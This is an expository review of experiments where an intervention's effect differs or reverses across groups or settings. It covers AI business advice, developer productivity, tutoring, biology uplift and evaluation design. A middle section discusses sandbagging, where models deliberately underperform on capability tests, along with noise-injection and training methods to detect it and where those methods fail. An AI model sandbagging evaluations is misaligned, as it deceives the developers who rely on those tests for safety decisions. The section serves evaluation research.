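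The caution about the gain is appropriate. The loss is smaller than the gain in standard deviations, but it is better established because income varied less among the weaker businesses. The p-values in the online appendix, corrected for multiple tests, are 0.02 for the loss, 0.09 for the gain and 0.02 for the difference between them. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the results support the conclusion that the adviser harmed the weaker businesses and affected the stronger ones differently, but not that it helped the stronger ones.

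A second analysis in the working paper also supports a real gain. Otis and colleagues used machine learning to predict which owners would benefit most, then split the sample in half by predicted benefit. The half predicted to benefit more gained 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.14 to 0.56), and the other half lost 0.27 (0.12 to 0.43). Neither interval includes zero, so this grouping does show a crossover interaction. High performers were 34 percentage points more common in the half that gained. Gender and previous use of ChatGPT, the other two characteristics the researchers had planned to test, made no detectable difference.

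The results were weakest when the researchers put income on a scale close to a logarithm. They argue this scale is inappropriate because it exaggerates differences between incomes near zero.

### Choosing among suggestions

The two groups of owners used the adviser in much the same way. Low performers sent about 19 messages on average and high performers about 16, on similar topics. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess whether a business was a high or low performer from its owner's questions, but it did no better than chance. It also failed when given the adviser's answers instead.

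The groups made different changes to their businesses. The researchers asked all the owners to describe recent changes and searched the descriptions for keywords. High performers with the adviser used more uncommon words than those without it, which suggests more specific changes. One owner found another source of power for use during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Low performers with the adviser more often mentioned discounts or advertising, which can cost a business money without bringing in enough new customers.

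A small calculation shows how the same advice could have opposite effects. Suppose that an owner carries out n suggestions, a share q of which are good. If each good suggestion raises profit by g and each bad one lowers it by h, then

$$\text{effect} = n\,[\,qg - (1-q)h\,]$$

which is positive only if q is greater than h/(g + h). Say that a good suggestion adds 4% to profit and a bad one takes away 4%. An owner who carries out five suggestions gains 8% if 70% of them are good and loses 8% if only 30% are. A model that made fewer bad suggestions would raise q for everyone and might remove the loss, so a trial of GPT-4 from 2023 doesn't settle how a newer model would affect the same owners.

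Otis and colleagues use this account to explain why most earlier trials found the largest gains among the weakest workers. Those trials set narrow tasks, such as writing a press release, where nearly all of a model's suggestions were useful or nearly all were harmful, so the user's judgement mattered less.

The evidence for the account is weaker than the evidence for the effects themselves. The text analysis was exploratory, and the keywords can't show whether a discount was a good idea. The figures in Otis and colleagues' appendix also complicate the story:

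| Owners who mention discounts or advertising | Without the adviser | Estimated effect of the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 41.0% | +11.9 points |
| High performers | 54.7% | −4.5 points (not significant) |

Without the adviser, the stronger businesses mentioned discounts and advertising more often than the weaker ones. The adviser led the weaker businesses to mention them about as often, so discounts and advertising can't be harmful in every business. They may have suited the stronger businesses better, or the weaker ones may have lost money for a reason the keywords don't capture. An experiment that randomly assigned owners to carry out particular suggestions could distinguish between these explanations.

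### Software developers with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in an early 2025 trial that AI tools slowed software developers down, and in a second trial later that year that they sped developers up. In the first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had made them faster.

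*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite in an earlier trial of 96 Google engineers. It estimated that they did a complex assigned task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. The METR developers may have had less to gain because they already knew their projects. But the two trials also used different tools and tasks, so it's unclear from them which difference mattered.

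METR began its second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) compares the results, where a negative number means that AI saved time:

| Developers | Trial | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original developers | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

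Both of the later intervals include zero. On a logarithmic scale, the change between the first two rows is about 2.3 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent. That is reasonable evidence that the effect changed, but it doesn't establish that AI now saves these developers time. The ten who returned may also have differed from the other six from the start.

METR considers the later data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial in which they would have to do half of their tasks without it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

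If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, a trial can get the sign of the overall effect wrong. For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would add 5% to the time for 60 of them and cut the time for the other 40 by 40%. If the developer submits only the first 60, the trial will show that AI increases the time by 5%, even though it would save 13% of the time across all 100. The trial measures the effect correctly for the tasks it includes, but they are a biased sample of the developer's work.

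Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is. Time is also harder to measure when a developer works on something else while an AI agent runs. METR believes the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

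METR's argument about the direction of the bias assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up. They may not be able to, since their predictions in the first trial were wrong on average. The blogger TFD tested the assumption on METR's public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). TFD estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The average across the whole sample was 6%, and the developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

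These differences fit METR's argument, but they are tentative. TFD gives no margins of error and uses a one-hour threshold partly because it makes the difference larger. Both kinds of task also show an estimated time saving, so the estimates are evidence that AI saves more time on some tasks than on others, but not that it slows developers down on either. TFD also makes a rough adjustment for the missing data, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped those more. This raises the estimated saving to 20%.

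Without a reliable trial, some researchers have turned to other data. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that AI coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The estimate is also an average for one company, so it can't show whether some researchers gained and others lost.

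### Better practice, worse exams

AI assistance can improve people's performance while they use it but worsen their later performance without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews trials that distinguish between these two outcomes. In one trial of about a thousand high-school students, Bastani and colleagues gave some of them a mathematics tutor based on GPT-4. Those with the tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. An evaluator would recommend or reject the tutor depending on which of these two results they measured.

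Another group of students had a version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of students without AI, and their exam scores were not detectably lower. Both versions used the same model, so the difference in results came from the instructions and restrictions around it. The exam result is less certain than the gain in practice scores, because the study may have missed a real loss.

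In other trials that Fan reviews, AI assistance sometimes lowered and sometimes raised people's unaided performance. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In trials with 1,222 participants in total, Liu and colleagues found that AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations among 211 participants, and most of the gain remained a week later.

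How people used the assistant may explain some of the disagreement. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the losses were concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, people who asked for explanations kept their gains when they later had to work alone, while those who had the assistant write for them did not. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more able or motivated ones may have chosen to ask for explanations.

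Trials that assign people a way of using AI, such as the one comparing two versions of the mathematics tutor, provide better evidence. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 participants practised empathic communication themselves while the AI assessed their attempts and guided them. Their skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures.

Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, recruited 318 university students for a short course in game theory or Python programming and gave two thirds of them access to GPT while they studied. All the students then took an exam without GPT. Students who had first tried a problem themselves, or who had checked and corrected the model's answers, scored higher than students without access. Those who had ignored the model or copied its answers did about as well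 as students without access, and in some cases worse.

The last comparison can't show that copying harms learning. Students chose whether to copy or check after the trial began, and those who copied might have done badly without AI too.

Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to use the model actively. Yi and colleagues suggest that this is an important reason better-prepared students tended to benefit more. However, differences in behaviour left most of the advantage of a stronger background unexplained in both courses. In game theory, they accounted for only 14% of the link between university ranking and exam scores, and 19% of the link between prior knowledge and exam scores. In Python the shares were just over 30%, but only 81 students took that course.

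### Gaps that narrow without a reversal

AI can also reduce inequality by helping everyone and helping the weakest most. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. The participants had to work out the cause from several documents and propose a solution. Some, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

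The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people who had completed less than half of a degree and by 0.83 among people with more education. The more educated group led by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it, so the assistant closed about three quarters of the gap. Because both groups gained, the decision to offer the assistant would be the same for both.

The participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others. The less educated group did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, though it still trailed the more educated group by 0.20. The mathematics trial had a different result, but its follow-up measured something else. Cruces and colleagues asked people to explain and recall a problem they had just worked on, while students in the mathematics trial had to solve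 exam problems by themselves. Cruces and colleagues therefore present their follow-up as a check on whether people had merely delegated the task, not as a general test of learning.

Earlier results differ on whether less skilled or more skilled people gain more from AI. In a trial with management consultants, AI improved the performance of the weaker half by about 43% and of the stronger half by 17%. At a customer-support company, novice and less skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more issues per hour, while the most experienced agents gained little. By contrast, a study of more than 160,000 software developers found gains mainly among the experienced, and an experiment at a university debating competition found larger gains for the more able. Of the studies discussed, the Kenyan trial is the clearest case in which a group of users did worse with AI.

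### An adviser that sometimes stays silent

Differences between users also matter when a developer changes how an assistant behaves. An assistant that withholds advice when it is unsure should make fewer mistakes, but users may then respond differently to the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants on all eight decisions and withheld advice from the others on two. On the last two decisions, both groups received the same kind of advice, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

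| Participants | AI always advises | AI sometimes abstains | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| 340 others | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

Weighted by group size, the two effects nearly cancel, averaging about −0.1 points. The evidence that the groups respond differently to abstention is stronger than the evidence for an effect in either group. Before adjustment for other variables, the difference between the groups is about 2.2 times its standard error, compared with about 1.8 times for the rise among self-rated experts and about 1.3 times for the fall among the others. The fall could easily be due to chance.

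The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts tire of weighing advice against their own judgement, and that occasional abstention gives them a rest. Another explanation is possible, because on two decisions in the middle of the experiment, the AI that always advised recommended an alternative even to people who had already chosen a good option. Confident users may have lost patience with being second-guessed. If so, they would respond less favourably to abstention when it was compared with an AI that confirmed good choices.

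Accepting more advice does not always improve decisions. Each decision had two equally good options, so people who had already picked one of them gained nothing by switching to the other. However, an exploratory analysis found that abstention made the self-rated experts' final choices more accurate.

### Novices in biology

In biology, an AI system that helps novices with legitimate research could also help someone who wants to cause harm. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without a background in biology difficult tasks to do on a computer. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from 2025. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests with only the internet, and novices with the models did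 better than them on three.

Novices did better with a model than without one, but the models often did better still when they answered alone. The effect of combining the two can therefore be positive or negative, depending on whether the baseline is the novice or the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants weren't getting the best out of the models. Comparing with the novice alone shows how much AI adds to a novice's abilities, while comparing with the model alone indicates how much more a better user might achieve.

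Laboratory work gave a much less clear result. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory, with or without help from AI. On the main outcome, four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference of one person doesn't show that AI hindered the novices. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate.

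The researchers later fitted a statistical model to the results from individual tasks, which contain more information than the main outcome. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but with a wide interval. The trial's estimates therefore point in opposite directions, and neither is precise enough to establish a gain or a loss. The results on computer-based tasks are much firmer, but they can't substitute for laboratory results, because practical work also requires skills that a written answer doesn't test.

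Uplift can also change as people learn to use AI, even if the model stays the same. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies, and one of them described two questions that people often confuse: how well people perform with AI now, and how well they would perform a few years after a model's release, once they had become much better at using it. A trial with today's novices answers the first question. The second may matter more for a decision about releasing a model, particularly if the developer could not withdraw the model later.

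## What goes wrong when a capability test assumes one direction?

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A low score is reassuring only if the model couldn't have done much better under other conditions. Evaluators therefore use *elicitation*, which means choosing prompts, tools and training to bring out the model's best performance. Elicitation has to overcome accidental underperformance and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

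An evaluator who assumes that elicitation works in one direction can draw wrong conclusions. The highest setting may not give the highest score, a setting between two others may give a score outside the range of theirs, and a change that raises a score may not mean that the model was hiding an ability.

### Elicitation that lowers scores

More elicitation can lower a model's score, so the most heavily elicited version of a model may not show the limit of its ability. Longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, as described earlier, and so can training meant to bring out hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test, and a blue team had to work out which two.

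One of the blue team's methods was to train the models on about 4,000 examples of complying with harmful requests, which had restored hidden performance in earlier studies. The training almost eliminated refusals, but it also lowered the models' scores on most of the tests and didn't improve any model. The damage was particularly problematic on tasks that require tool use, including a set of hacking challenges. An evaluator who tested only the retrained models would have underestimated what they could do.

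Prompts don't have a consistent order of strength either. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including instructions to try harder and passages from the Bible. Different models responded to different prompts, so no single prompt could serve as the strongest setting for all of them. Some honest models improved with text unrelated to the task, and some did slightly better when told to underperform. A model's best score across all the prompts shows that it can do at least that well, unless luck inflated the score, but another prompt might raise it further.

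### Testing only the extremes

Suppose that a developer will add safeguards to any model that completes at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. To save money, it tests a new model with only a small and a large reasoning budget. These are the invented results, along with the score at a budget the developer did not test:

| Reasoning budget (tokens) | 1,000 | 8,000 (untested) | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
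| Tasks completed | 41% | 58% | 46% |

The model scores below the threshold on both tests, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. A user who tries a few budgets will soon find one at which the model exceeds the threshold. The two scores would limit the accuracy at budgets between them only if accuracy moved in one direction as the budget grew, and the developer can't tell whether it does from two points.

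The developer's conclusion could be wrong even if no budget between the two were dangerous. Suppose the model completes 41 of 100 tasks with the small budget and 46 with the large one, including 30 that it completes with both. It then completes 57 with at least one of the budgets. A user who can tell whether an attack has worked could try both budgets and exceed the threshold, although neither score does.

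### Adding noise to find sandbagging

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a test for sandbagging that relies on a non-monotonic response. They add noise, in the form of small random numbers, to a model's weights, which are the values it learned in training. They expected noise almost never to improve an honest model substantially, because the model is already performing as well as it can. In a sandbagging model, however, some noise might disrupt the sandbagging before it destroys the underlying ability, so the score would rise at moderate noise levels and fall at higher ones.

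They increased the strength of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, because models became incoherent beyond that. With five random seeds, a full test requires about 500 evaluations of noisy models. Most of the sandbagging models were ordinary chat models with an instruction to answer badly, and the same models without that instruction served as honest controls. The outcome was the *improvement ratio*, the best accuracy with noise divided by the accuracy without it. Some of the average ratios were:

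| Model and test | Honest | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |

Across all models and tests, the ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.29 for sandbagging ones. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was right in about 96% of cases, including cases with models it had not seen. Tice and colleagues concluded that the increases are distinctive enough to identify sandbagging without comparing the model to an honest version.

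The most convincing result comes from Mistral Large, which wasn't told to underperform but read a document that gave it a reason to do badly at arithmetic. It solved 20 of 30 problems without noise, while two of its noisy versions solved all 30. A model with a true accuracy of two thirds would solve all 30 by luck only about once in 190,000 attempts. In this case, noise almost certainly restored an ability that the model wasn't using.

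A high ratio is harder to interpret when the model starts below chance. Phi-3-medium must have scored below 10% on the science test, since its ratio was above 10 and accuracy can't exceed 100%. Guessing would score 25% if each question had four options. If the model had started at 2.4%, noise that made it guess at random would have produced a ratio of about 10 without revealing any knowledge of science. An evaluator therefore needs to know the best accuracy as well as the ratio.

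### Luck in the best of many runs

Taylor and colleagues used almost the same statistic when they tried noise injection:

$$\text{improvement ratio} = \frac{\text{best accuracy over all noise levels and seeds}}{\text{mean accuracy without noise}}$$

Because the top of this fraction is a maximum and the bottom is an average, luck will usually push the ratio above 1 even if noise has no effect, just as it exaggerated the accuracy at the best stopping point for reasoning. The size of this bias depends on the number of runs, the number of questions and the model's true accuracy. For 50 independent runs on a test of 100 questions, the expected values are:

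| True accuracy | Expected best of 50 runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.4% | 1.47 |
| 50% | 61.2% | 1.22 |
| 80% | 88.5% | 1.11 |

Tice and colleagues did far more runs, yet all but one of the ratios they found for honest models were smaller than any of these. This is probably because the runs weren't independent. Very weak noise leaves most answers unchanged, and strong noise lowers accuracy, so luck could plausibly raise the score only at noise levels in between.

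An evaluator can measure the bias in practice by testing an honest control with the same questions, noise levels and seeds, since the control's ratio will also include the luck of the best run. Comparing a suspect model's ratio with the control's is therefore much better than comparing it with 1.

But the control fully corrects for luck only if its accuracy is similar to the suspect model's, and a sandbagging model scores lower by design. In the table, an honest model with 80% accuracy and a sandbagging one with 20% accuracy would have ratios of 1.11 and 1.47, even though noise affects neither. The small difference between 1.07 and 1.18 for Llama 3 8B is therefore weak evidence that noise affects the two versions differently.

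A control that is already accurate also has little room to improve. The control for Mistral Large had a ratio of 1.075, which is what a rise from 93% to 100% would give. It had probably reached the maximum score, in which case the noise could not have raised its ratio any further.

### Noise injection on other models

Taylor and colleagues tried noise injection only after their contest had ended, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They first confirmed that it worked on models instructed to underperform, where the ratio was typically about 2. They then applied it to the contest's two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, both based on Llama 3.3 70B. They could switch off the underperformance, which gave them a non-sandbagging control for each model.

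The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were performing well. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but it is smaller than the spread within each group (0.116 and 0.076), so an evaluator could not use the ratio from a single task to decide whether a model was sandbagging. The average for sandbagging would fall within the range that Tice and colleagues found for honest models. Cedar reached 1.25 on two tests, but noise also often raised its scores with the underperformance switched off, usually by less.

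Luck may also explain some of the difference between 1.094 and 1.038. On the hacking challenges, Cedar scored 31% when sandbagging and 58% when not. With the same number of questions, luck would raise the ratio about 1.75 times as far above 1 at 31% accuracy as at 58%. On a tic-tac-toe test, the honest version of Cedar already scored 96%, so its ratio could not exceed 1.04.

The ratio had a correlation of 0.74 with how far a model had fallen below the original Llama on the same task, and the relationship was similar whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise injection detects underperformance whatever its cause. For example, noise raised Oak's scores on two tests where the red team had not meant it to sandbag.

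The correlation probably overstates the relationship, because both quantities depend on the model's score without noise. If that score is low by chance, the model will seem to have fallen further below the original Llama, and noise will seem to help it more.

Noise injection can also miss real sandbagging, so a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that a model is doing its best. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if noise disrupts the sandbagging more than it disrupts the ability being tested, which may be less likely on difficult tasks. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, their co-author Fabien Roger reports that noise was "surprisingly ineffective" in an experiment that combined it with further training.

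### Higher scores without sandbagging

Random noise can also raise the scores of models that nobody suspects of sandbagging. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. A larger share of the changes improved accuracy in larger models, and on some tasks most of the changes helped. This conflicts with the expectation that noise will almost never substantially improve an honest model, and suggests that it may become less reliable as models grow.

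The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, so two tests could lead an evaluator to opposite conclusions about the same noise.

Gan and Isola considered whether sandbagging could explain the gains but rejected the idea, mainly because their method also substantially improved OLMo 3 7B. That model's training data and methods are public, so they could check that nobody had trained it to underperform.

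On a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 86.7% accuracy. Of the test questions, 19.0% were newly marked correct only because the model now gave its answer in the format that the grading program expected. Another 12.3% were problems that the model had previously got wrong. The model could already solve the first group, but the grading program couldn't recognise its answers. For that group, noise revealed a real shortfall in elicitation, even though the model wasn't deliberately concealing its ability.

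These gains are larger than a single noisy model would achieve, because Gan and Isola selected the 50 best noisy versions and had them vote on each answer. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested how much of the improvement requires noise in the weights at all. They compared several methods on 500 mathematics problems with the chat version of OLMo 3 7B:

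| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 63.3% |
| Noise in the weights, selection and voting | 74.7% |
| Unchanged weights, repeated sampling and voting | 77.7% |
| Unchanged weights, noise in the scores for the next word, selection and voting | 81.3% |

The methods that left the weights unchanged did at least as well as the one that changed them. Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to producing varied answers, selecting the best ones and taking a vote. They don't rule out that useful changes to the weights exist, but the results can be explained without them.

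Their experiments also include a case where a higher score did not reflect more skill. On a chemistry test, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored at most 6.9% with sampling and voting, but 24.9% with noise added to its weights and selection among the noisy versions. However, the noisy versions gave the same answer, the most common one, to 76% of the questions, and giving it every time would have scored 31.9%.

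Retesting on new questions helps separate lasting gains from lucky ones. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 18 models in which researchers tried 300 random changes at several strengths, kept the 20 with the highest scores and retested those on new questions. On school mathematics problems, only about a fifth of the 20 still improved the model on average. If any rise counted as an improvement, even useless changes would pass this second test nearly half the time. Most of the apparent gains were probably due to luck, and the ratio used to detect sandbagging has no such second test.

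### Training on one correct answer

The method that worked best in the contest was to train a model on a single correct solution to a problem from the test. Taylor and colleagues found that this restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on the tasks where they had been underperforming. It could not show how much a model had been hiding, however, because it sometimes raised scores for other reasons:

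| Model and test | Before training | Underperformance switched off | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagging), hacking | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Oak (sandbagging), hacking | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Baobab (honest), difficult science | 55% | not applicable | 65% |
| Baobab (honest), tic-tac-toe | 28% | not applicable | 98% |

Cedar's gain almost exactly matches the amount it was hiding. Oak gained 36 points, although switching off its underperformance raised its score by only 13. The honest model scored nearly perfectly at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so the model could win by copying the moves in the example, without any hidden skill at the game.

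Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, without first having to find out whether a model is sandbagging. For that purpose, it doesn't matter why a score was too low. But the training can make a capability look greater than it is if the model learns something specific to the test, as in tic-tac-toe.

### The strongest setting or the highest score

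The recommended training also requires choosing how many times to repeat the example. Taylor and colleagues trained each model on it up to 64 times. They tested the model before training and after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 repetitions, then kept the version with the highest score. If they had tested only after 64 repetitions, they would have been assuming that more repetitions could never lower the score.

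The same ambiguity can arise in a safety policy that requires "maximum elicitation". A developer might comply by turning every setting up to its maximum, or by reporting the highest score from a range of settings. In the earlier reasoning-budget example, the largest budget would give 46%, just below the danger threshold, while a search that included 8,000 tokens would give 58%. A requirement to report the highest score would also need to specify which settings to try, because a developer that tested only the two extremes would still report 46%.

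Testing a model at more settings and reporting its best score tends to overstate its ability, because the best score is partly luck. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at each of six settings, the best score from six independent 100-question tests would average about 56%. In a test for dangerous abilities, this overestimate could lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, whereas missing a peak in ability between two tested settings could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

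## How should an evaluation be designed to reveal a reversal?

An evaluation can reveal a reversal only if it tests some conditions where the effect is positive and others where it is negative, and keeps their results separate. Evaluators make most of these design choices before they collect any data.

### Conditions and reference

A sensible first step is to list the conditions that might reverse the effect, each with a reason based on a mechanism or an earlier result. *Development of a Bayesian response-adaptive trial design* describes a planned trial of dexamethasone for heavy menstrual bleeding. Clinicians could not guarantee that higher doses would always work better, so the planners decided to test up to six doses instead of comparing only the highest feasible dose with a placebo. *Design considerations and analysis planning of a phase 2a proof of concept* describes an arthritis trial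 whose planners prepared for a U-shaped response because a related drug had seemed to produce one. The list should be short, because each extra split of the data leaves fewer observations in each group and makes it more likely that a reversal will appear by chance.

The evaluator then has to fix the reference condition. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) shows how much this matters. It varied the language of the prompt and the language of the response separately, and measured the length of the response. Its fitted coefficients imply these differences in words from an English response to an English prompt:

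| | English response | Norwegian response | Effect of responding in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | reference | −224 | −224 |
| Norwegian prompt | −160 | −83 | +76 |

Responses were longer when the two languages matched. The paper gives −224 as the "main effect" of responding in Norwegian, but that is the effect under English prompts only. An analyst who took Norwegian prompts as the reference would report +76, and the average of the two is −74. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains that the result depends on how the factors are coded. A regression with an interaction gives the effect of one factor when the other is 0 if both are coded as 0 or 1, and the average effect if they are coded as −0.5 and +0.5. Reporting all four cells avoids the problem, as it does with the lung cancer data.

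### Doses

Two doses can't reveal curvature, because a straight line passes through any two points. According to NIST's *Response surface designs*, part of a US government handbook on engineering statistics, a curve with one bend needs at least three levels of a factor, and a more complex one needs at least four. These are minimums for fitting a smooth curve, and they don't guarantee that the experiment will find a narrow peak. Take these invented scores:

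| Reasoning tokens | 500 | 1,600 | 5,000 | 16,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 68% | 55% | 54% | 53% |

An evaluator who tested only 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens would see an almost flat line. Testing five doses reveals the peak here only because of how they are spaced. If they had been spaced evenly from 500 to 50,000 tokens, the second would have been at about 12,900, far beyond the peak.

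The doses in the table increase by a constant factor of about 3.2, so they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. *EthoCRED*, a framework for studies of how chemicals affect animal behaviour, recommends this factor, with 10 as the upper limit. Logarithmic spacing suits a dose that ranges over several orders of magnitude, such as reasoning tokens, when the turning point is unknown. It can't include zero, so the evaluator has to add the reference condition separately. Linear spacing is better for a narrow range that includes zero or negative values, such as steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

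No fixed number of doses is always enough. A systematic review for the European Food Safety Authority used only studies with at least five dose groups, according to the Committee on Toxicity's *Draft EFSA Scientific Committee Opinion on biological plausibility of non-monotonic dose responses* (2021). The location of a reversal also matters. Under the process in the *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses*, the usual method for setting a safe limit still applies if the reversal is at the high end of the curve, but a reversal at the low end needs further scrutiny. An evaluator of an AI system can put extra doses in the range people will use, or near the point where a decision would change.

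Adding doses adaptively often requires less testing. The dexamethasone trial planned to adjust the share of patients on each dose as results came in. An AI evaluator could start with widely spaced doses and then test more on either side of the highest-scoring one. Because the highest score is partly luck, the final comparison should use questions that were not used to choose the doses.

### Several factors at once

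Testing one change at a time can't show whether its effect depends on another. In the language study, an experiment with only English prompts would have found that Norwegian responses are shorter and stopped there. A *factorial design* tests combinations of factors. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for example, combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, which makes 27 conditions. It measures an interaction by subtracting a prediction from the actual score:

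$$I = Y_{\text{actual}} - (Y_{\text{base}} + \Delta_f + \Delta_p + \Delta_u)$$

Each Δ is the effect of changing one factor alone. A negative I means that the combined effect is worse than the sum of the separate effects, but it doesn't mean that any effect has reversed. If each change lowers the score by 5 points alone and all three together lower it by 25, I is −10, and every change may still be harmful in every combination. To find a reversal, the evaluator has to compare the effect of one factor across the settings of the others.

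A full factorial design with three levels per factor needs 81 combinations for four factors and 729 for six. Testing two levels of each factor, plus a single point at the centre of all the ranges, requires fewer combinations. If the result at the centre differs from the average of the other points, at least one factor has a curved effect. NIST warns that such a design can't show which one. It can also miss curvature altogether, because opposite curvatures cancel out. If accuracy peaks in the middle of one factor's range and dips equally far in the middle of another's, the result at the centre will match the average.

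Testing a balanced selection of the combinations also reduces the number of runs needed. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a small language model using 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each run twice. One change was a gate on the model's attention layers. The outcome was *loss*, or error in predicting text, so lower is better. Adding the gate alone to the baseline model lowered loss by 0.019, but averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate raised loss by 0.0018, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

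Sengupta's results for pairs of changes suggest a crossover, in which the gate lowered loss by about 0.010 without Muon and raised it by about 0.013 with it. But the design can't separate some effects from others, a limit called *aliasing*. In the 16 chosen combinations, the gate and Muon were both on or both off exactly when an odd number of the other three changes were on. The apparent interaction between the gate and Muon could therefore be a joint effect of the other three.

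There is some reason to suspect such joint effects. Based on the results for single changes and pairs, the gate alone should barely affect the baseline model (about +0.001). The measured effect was −0.019, though from only one run with the gate and one without. Repeating the same 16 combinations would not resolve this, but running some of the other 16 could.

### Pairing and wording

An evaluator can give a model the same questions with and without a change, or use different questions for each condition. Using the same questions is usually more precise. Suppose a model answers 800 questions under both conditions, and gains and losses nearly cancel. If f is the share of answers that flip, the standard error of the average effect is about √(f/800). This is 1.1 points if 10% of the answers flip, compared with 2.5 points for 1,600 different questions, 800 per condition, with accuracy near 50%.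 If half of the answers flip, pairing is no more precise, but it still lets the evaluator count positive and negative flips, which is impossible when each question appears in only one condition.

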